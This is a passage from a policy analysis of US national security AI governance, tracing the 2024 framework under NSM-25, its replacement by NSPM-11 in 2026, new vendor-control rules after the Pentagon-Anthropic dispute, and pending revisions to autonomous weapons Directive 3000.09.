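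Later that year, the Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) reported that the department's governance council met regularly, that it had an initial list of AI uses, and that it was writing guidance on the minimum practices. It reported no waivers, but this referred to waivers under M-24-10, months before the framework's own safeguards took effect. The department may have been behind on AI policy, as the DoD Inspector General found that two basic policy documents on AI were still drafts in June 2024, more than two years after the deputy secretary had ordered the department to develop an AI policy.

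The best evidence comes from the intelligence agencies. Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, signed ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 17 January 2025, three days before Biden left office. The directive required each intelligence element to designate a Chief AI Officer within 30 days, carry out impact assessments consistent with the framework, keep an inventory, and report waivers to the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer within three days. It went further than the framework by requiring a central registry of AI models, periodic audits, and a notice to recipients when AI had produced or substantially influenced the data they received, unless security prevented it. After Trump took office, officials amended the directive to reflect his orders against diversity programs but kept its references to NSM-25 and the framework.

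The directive is evidence that the agencies had orders, but not that they carried them out. No department appears to have published a waiver count under the framework or a list of added categories. Some may exist in classified form or have been published without outsiders noticing, but the waiver count was supposed to be public and unclassified. The framework was in force for more than nineteen months, which should have been long enough for at least one department to publish its count.

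Civilian agencies' public AI inventories have shown where safeguards were unfinished or waived. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reported from the Justice Department's inventory that the FBI had not finished its required assessments of bias, safety and performance. FedScoop found that most agencies' inventories did not mention waivers, but identified one by the Energy Department, of independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. People outside government could not have learned of these lapses and waivers from the inventories that the framework required.

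### The objection that agencies policed themselves

Toomey's main objection, quoted in FedScoop, was that security agencies "must not be left to police themselves". The agencies decided which uses were high-impact, tested the systems, judged the results and granted the waivers, mostly in secret. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, wrote in Just Security that it would be a problem if intelligence agencies were "grading [their] own homework" and called for a mandatory external oversight board. She welcomed the whistleblower protections but did not think they could replace such a board. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024) also found no clear requirement for independent oversight and little detail about what public reports would contain.

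Faiza Patel supported the objection by citing the record of the Department of Homeland Security. The department had a civil rights office and a privacy office, but she argued that weak powers and a lack of support from leaders had kept them from stopping religious profiling and intelligence reports on journalists. She expected the annual reports to lack detail, as earlier ones often had. She also complained that the public did not know which programs fell under the framework and which under M-24-10. OMB (2024) had offered a partial answer when it issued the civilian rules, arguing that the law limits which systems an agency may designate as national security systems. That limit restrains agencies from moving an ordinary system under the secret rules, but it does not help outsiders find out which rules cover a particular program.

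The usual defense of secrecy is that classified work cannot be open to everyone. In NSM-25, Biden acknowledged that the need to protect secrets might leave the public without information about AI in national security. If the State Department published how its visa tool worked, for example, a hostile intelligence service could coach its agents to avoid being flagged. On the White House press call, officials described internal checks, including the accreditation of systems and a group of lawyers working on new legal questions. The framework also left the existing powers of inspectors general and congressional committees in place.

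This is a good argument against publishing everything, but a weaker one against independent review. Inspectors general and members of the congressional intelligence committees already handle classified material, as does the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs. Patel suggested the board as a model, or even as the reviewer. The board could have examined the visa tool's error rates without revealing them to an adversary. The framework did not mention the board, and it assigned no outside body to check whether an agency had classified its uses correctly or tested them properly.

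## What happened to the framework under President Trump

Only one of the framework's deadlines, the 60-day limit for appointing officials and boards, fell while Biden was in office. The 180-day and 270-day deadlines fell under Trump, on 22 April and 21 July 2025, so most of the work went to officials who had not written the policy and whose party had campaigned against Biden's approach to AI.

### From January 2025 to June 2026

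Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told senior officials to review the actions agencies had taken under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with his own policy. Other measures could stand, although Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes the new order as an instruction to end all of Biden's measures regulating advanced AI. The review seems to have covered NSM-25, since Biden had asked for the memorandum in the revoked order, but Trump left it in place until June 2026.

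In January 2025, Shaw (2025) noted in *The National Security Memo on AI* that Trump could weaken the memorandum without formally repealing it, by quietly telling agencies to stop carrying out parts of it. Shaw expected the provisions on bias to go first, and work on computing infrastructure and foreign threats to continue. He thought the provisions on testing and risk management might also survive, because they placed no obligations on private companies. He warned, however, that the administration might find it easier to repeal everything and write replacements, which it did. His forecasts about individual provisions were also fairly accurate, since NSPM-11 drops the bias checks but keeps testing, computing and intelligence on foreign AI.

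In April 2025, the month the framework's safeguards took effect, Trump's budget office replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21. The framework had relied on M-24-10's list of risky uses to presume that facial recognition inside the United States was high-impact, and it was now unclear whether that presumption still held. Shaw had expected that repealing M-24-10 would stop the framework from incorporating the list. A lawyer could also have argued that the framework kept the list as it stood in 2024, or that it now incorporated the new list in M-25-21. The framework's general test for high-impact uses still applied, but an agency that wanted to avoid the safeguards could now argue that the 2024 list did not.

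The Pentagon changed direction before the White House did. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy accepting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Alignment is how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it. The strategy was nearly the opposite of the framework's rule for high-impact uses, which was still in force and required the benefits of each use to meaningfully outweigh its risks. Officers would probably have followed the strategy, because it was newer and came from the head of their own department.

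### The rescission

President Trump ended the framework with one sentence in Section 3(f) of the White House memorandum. The sentence "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance" but does not name the framework.

The phrase "associated guidance" almost certainly covers the framework. Biden ordered the framework in section 4.2 of NSM-25, his White House published the two together, and departments had to follow the framework because of NSM-25. If it had survived, agencies would also have faced two sets of rules for the same systems, because section 3(c) of NSPM-11 orders a new policy on AI in national security systems. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) reached the same conclusion four days later in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

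It is less clear whether the phrase covers rules that agencies wrote to carry out the framework, such as the intelligence community's directive, ICD 505. Under section 3(e), agencies must update their policies once the new guidance is out, which suggests that those policies did not all lapse on 5 June. On that reading, an intelligence agency still had to carry out impact assessments under ICD 505, although the directive's standard for those assessments was a framework that no longer applied.

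### The two texts compared

| Subject | Framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Nine prohibited uses | No AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | A general test and seven presumed activities | No such category |
| Inventory | Yearly, to the national security adviser | None, though the new policy must include "reporting requirements" |
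| Waivers | Let an agency skip a safeguard; reported within three days | Let an agency keep a vendor it should drop; reported within 30 days |
| Oversight officials | Chief AI Officers, boards and separate oversight officials | None created; commanders, directors and agency heads are responsible |
| Nuclear use | No removing the human in the loop | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | No tracking of people solely for exercising their rights | No unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
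| Testing | Realistic tests, independent review and a bias check for high-impact uses | Security and functionality tests for AI systems generally |
| Accountability | Rules on misuse and protection for whistleblowers | The chain of command |

NSPM-11 has rough counterparts to only two of the nine bans, those on burdening speech and on tracking people for exercising their rights. It covers unlawful discrimination only through a general duty to respect the Constitution and civil liberties. It has nothing specific on emotion detection, inferring religion from a face scan, casualty estimates, final immigration decisions or unlabeled AI intelligence reports. It also doesn't address nuclear weapons, where the remaining constraints are section 1638 and the administration's promise to other governments.

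The change would matter if the FBI wanted to track everyone at an embassy protest. The framework banned tracking people solely because they attended, while NSPM-11 permits it if it is lawful and properly authorized. The word "unauthorized" could also cover an analyst who ran a lawful search without approval.

NSPM-11's wording on speech is broader than the framework's. The framework's ban did not cover lawful cuts to a former CIA officer's manuscript. NSPM-11 forbids AI that censors free speech, without the qualifier "unlawfully". Read literally, the new ban might cover those cuts, although the government would surely reply that removing secrets is not censorship.

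NSPM-11 also requires testing of more systems than the framework did, because the requirement applies whether or not a use is high-impact. But the tests cover only confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability (the ability to work with other systems). The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required", and the agency decides what it requires. In the earlier visa example, the State Department could have found the tool reliable without comparing its error rates for Pakistani applicants and for others. The ban on "ideological bias" would not obviously require that comparison either, because a difference in error rates is not in itself ideological.

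Making commanders answerable for AI has the advantage that nobody can blame the software, but it works less well if commanders lack the information to judge the system. NSPM-11 orders a training curriculum but drops the framework's requirement to share test results with users of high-impact systems. A commander could therefore be accountable for a strike without knowing how often the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

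### Control over vendors

NSPM-11 also addresses the power that an AI company keeps over a system after selling it, which the framework had largely not covered. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that runs a model on its own servers can ordinarily do all of this, for example by closing an account or replacing the model with a version that refuses more requests.

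Agencies must, as far as the law permits, terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, even if the company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads may set up a process for exceptions of up to a year, for example for urgent operations or testing.

The rule follows a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude was the first commercial language model authorized for classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. In early 2026 the company refused to remove contract terms that barred using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, as Liang reported. Hegseth insisted that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The company challenged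 the designation in two parallel lawsuits. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had nearly finished switching to other companies' models.

NSPM-11 names no company, and Anthropic's two terms probably would not have broken the rule against disabling systems. A clause that forbids a use does not disable a system, though the government could argue that it "prevents use". Hegseth had addressed such clauses more directly in January, when he instructed the department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the administration would have to apply the new policy contract by contract, and that she was waiting to see the wording.

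In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of essays by Nguyen and Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argued that the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what the government may lawfully do with it. He thought Congress should decide. The 2024 framework had partly answered that question, because the president himself had banned some uses that no statute clearly forbade. A vendor asked to help infer people's religion from face scans alone could have cited the ban. Since June 2026, a vendor that refuses such a request has had to show that it is illegal or risk losing its contract.

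### The argument over what changed

In NSPM-11, the White House criticized the old policy for "undue bureaucracy." Its *Fact Sheet* also accused NSM-25 of imposing "ideological mandates" and leaving troops dependent on single vendors. Neither document names a project that the framework delayed.

The charge of bureaucracy is plausible for something like the visa tool, which had to pass a long series of checks before officers could use it, but it does not fit the Pentagon's wartime record well. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. The framework was in force at the time, so either it did not slow the military much or commanders did not let it. On the complaint about single vendors, the White House's own fact sheet reports that the Pentagon reached agreements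 with eight AI companies for its classified networks in May 2026, a month before Trump rescinded NSM-25.

EPIC objected that NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect people's rights without explaining how, whereas the framework had given them concrete steps. It also criticized the memorandum's reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the United States. The memorandum's general requirement to follow the Constitution is not limited to citizens, and a president cannot cancel constitutional rights by memorandum. However, an agency could still read the wording as a signal to check its AI only for harm to citizens.

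Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden-era policies, saw "more continuity than change". He pointed out that both presidents wanted humans to remain responsible for military AI, and he thought it sensible to update Directive 3000.09. But he added that the memorandum's promises depend on whether anyone trusts the Trump White House to keep them. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break" either, and he praised the memorandum's emphasis on testing and control.

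Much of this disagreement comes from comparing different things. Horowitz and Shanahan looked at principles, which did not change much, while EPIC looked at procedures, whose loss was plain from the first day. Procedures matter more to a person whom a system wrongly flags as a terrorist. Klare compared NSPM-11 with Trump's own hands-off policy of 2025 and found it more cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) compared it with NSM-25 and found a "decisive shift" toward speed. These two findings can both be right because their baselines differ. The continuity view would become much stronger if the administration wrote new procedures to replace the old ones.

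### The rules since June 2026

Trump gave his officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems, a classified annex and a revised Directive 3000.09. None of the three appears to be public as of early December.

The new policy matters most for AI in national security systems, which the framework used to cover. Trump assigned the policy to his budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for those systems, and told them to keep it as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate. M-25-21 sets minimum practices for its own category of high-impact AI, so a policy modeled on it could restore a good part of what Trump rescinded. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets out how the committee works, but its stated purpose is cybersecurity, not deciding which uses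 of AI are acceptable. The officials may have finished the AI policy and kept it secret. The annex is classified by design, so the lack of a public text is not evidence of delay.

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 presumably still applies. It predates NSM-25, and Trump ordered an update of it, which implies that he did not mean to rescind it as "associated guidance". On 30 September, four weeks after the deadline, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the military. The Pentagon aims to have the command working by October 2027. Neither *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) nor *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, mentions a new directive.

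Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine veteran, had warned against a hasty rewrite. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he argued that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might trigger such incidents by manipulating poorly tested weapons. Shanahan thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a sweeping overhaul.

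A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That overstates what the directive requires, because it sets out a review process for weapons that choose their own targets. A former official from the office that rewrote the directive complained in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon wrongly believed it banned autonomous weapons.

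The revision could also address software that recommends targets to a commander. Such software is usually not an autonomous weapon under the directive, because a person still decides, and it is no longer covered by the framework's general test for high-impact uses. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the directive's definition to software that selects targets and directs weapons without further human intervention. This would cover the most automated systems but miss a program whose recommendations a tired officer approves every few seconds. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* calls for a clearer rule on what drones may do when a commander sends them against a particular formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before they arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt down each tank under the original approval.

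Congress may learn of a new directive before the public does. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Pentagon must brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and notify them within 30 days of waiving its requirements for a weapon. The waiver notice must be unclassified and give the reasons, but the Pentagon may add a classified annex.

The defense policy act for fiscal year 2026 also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027, covering performance, security and "compliance with ethical principles". The Pentagon must assess its major systems by January 2028. These requirements are the closest statutory equivalent to the framework's testing rules, but they bind only the Pentagon and count a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A targeting tool with 60 trained operators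 could fall below that threshold even if it supported many strikes.
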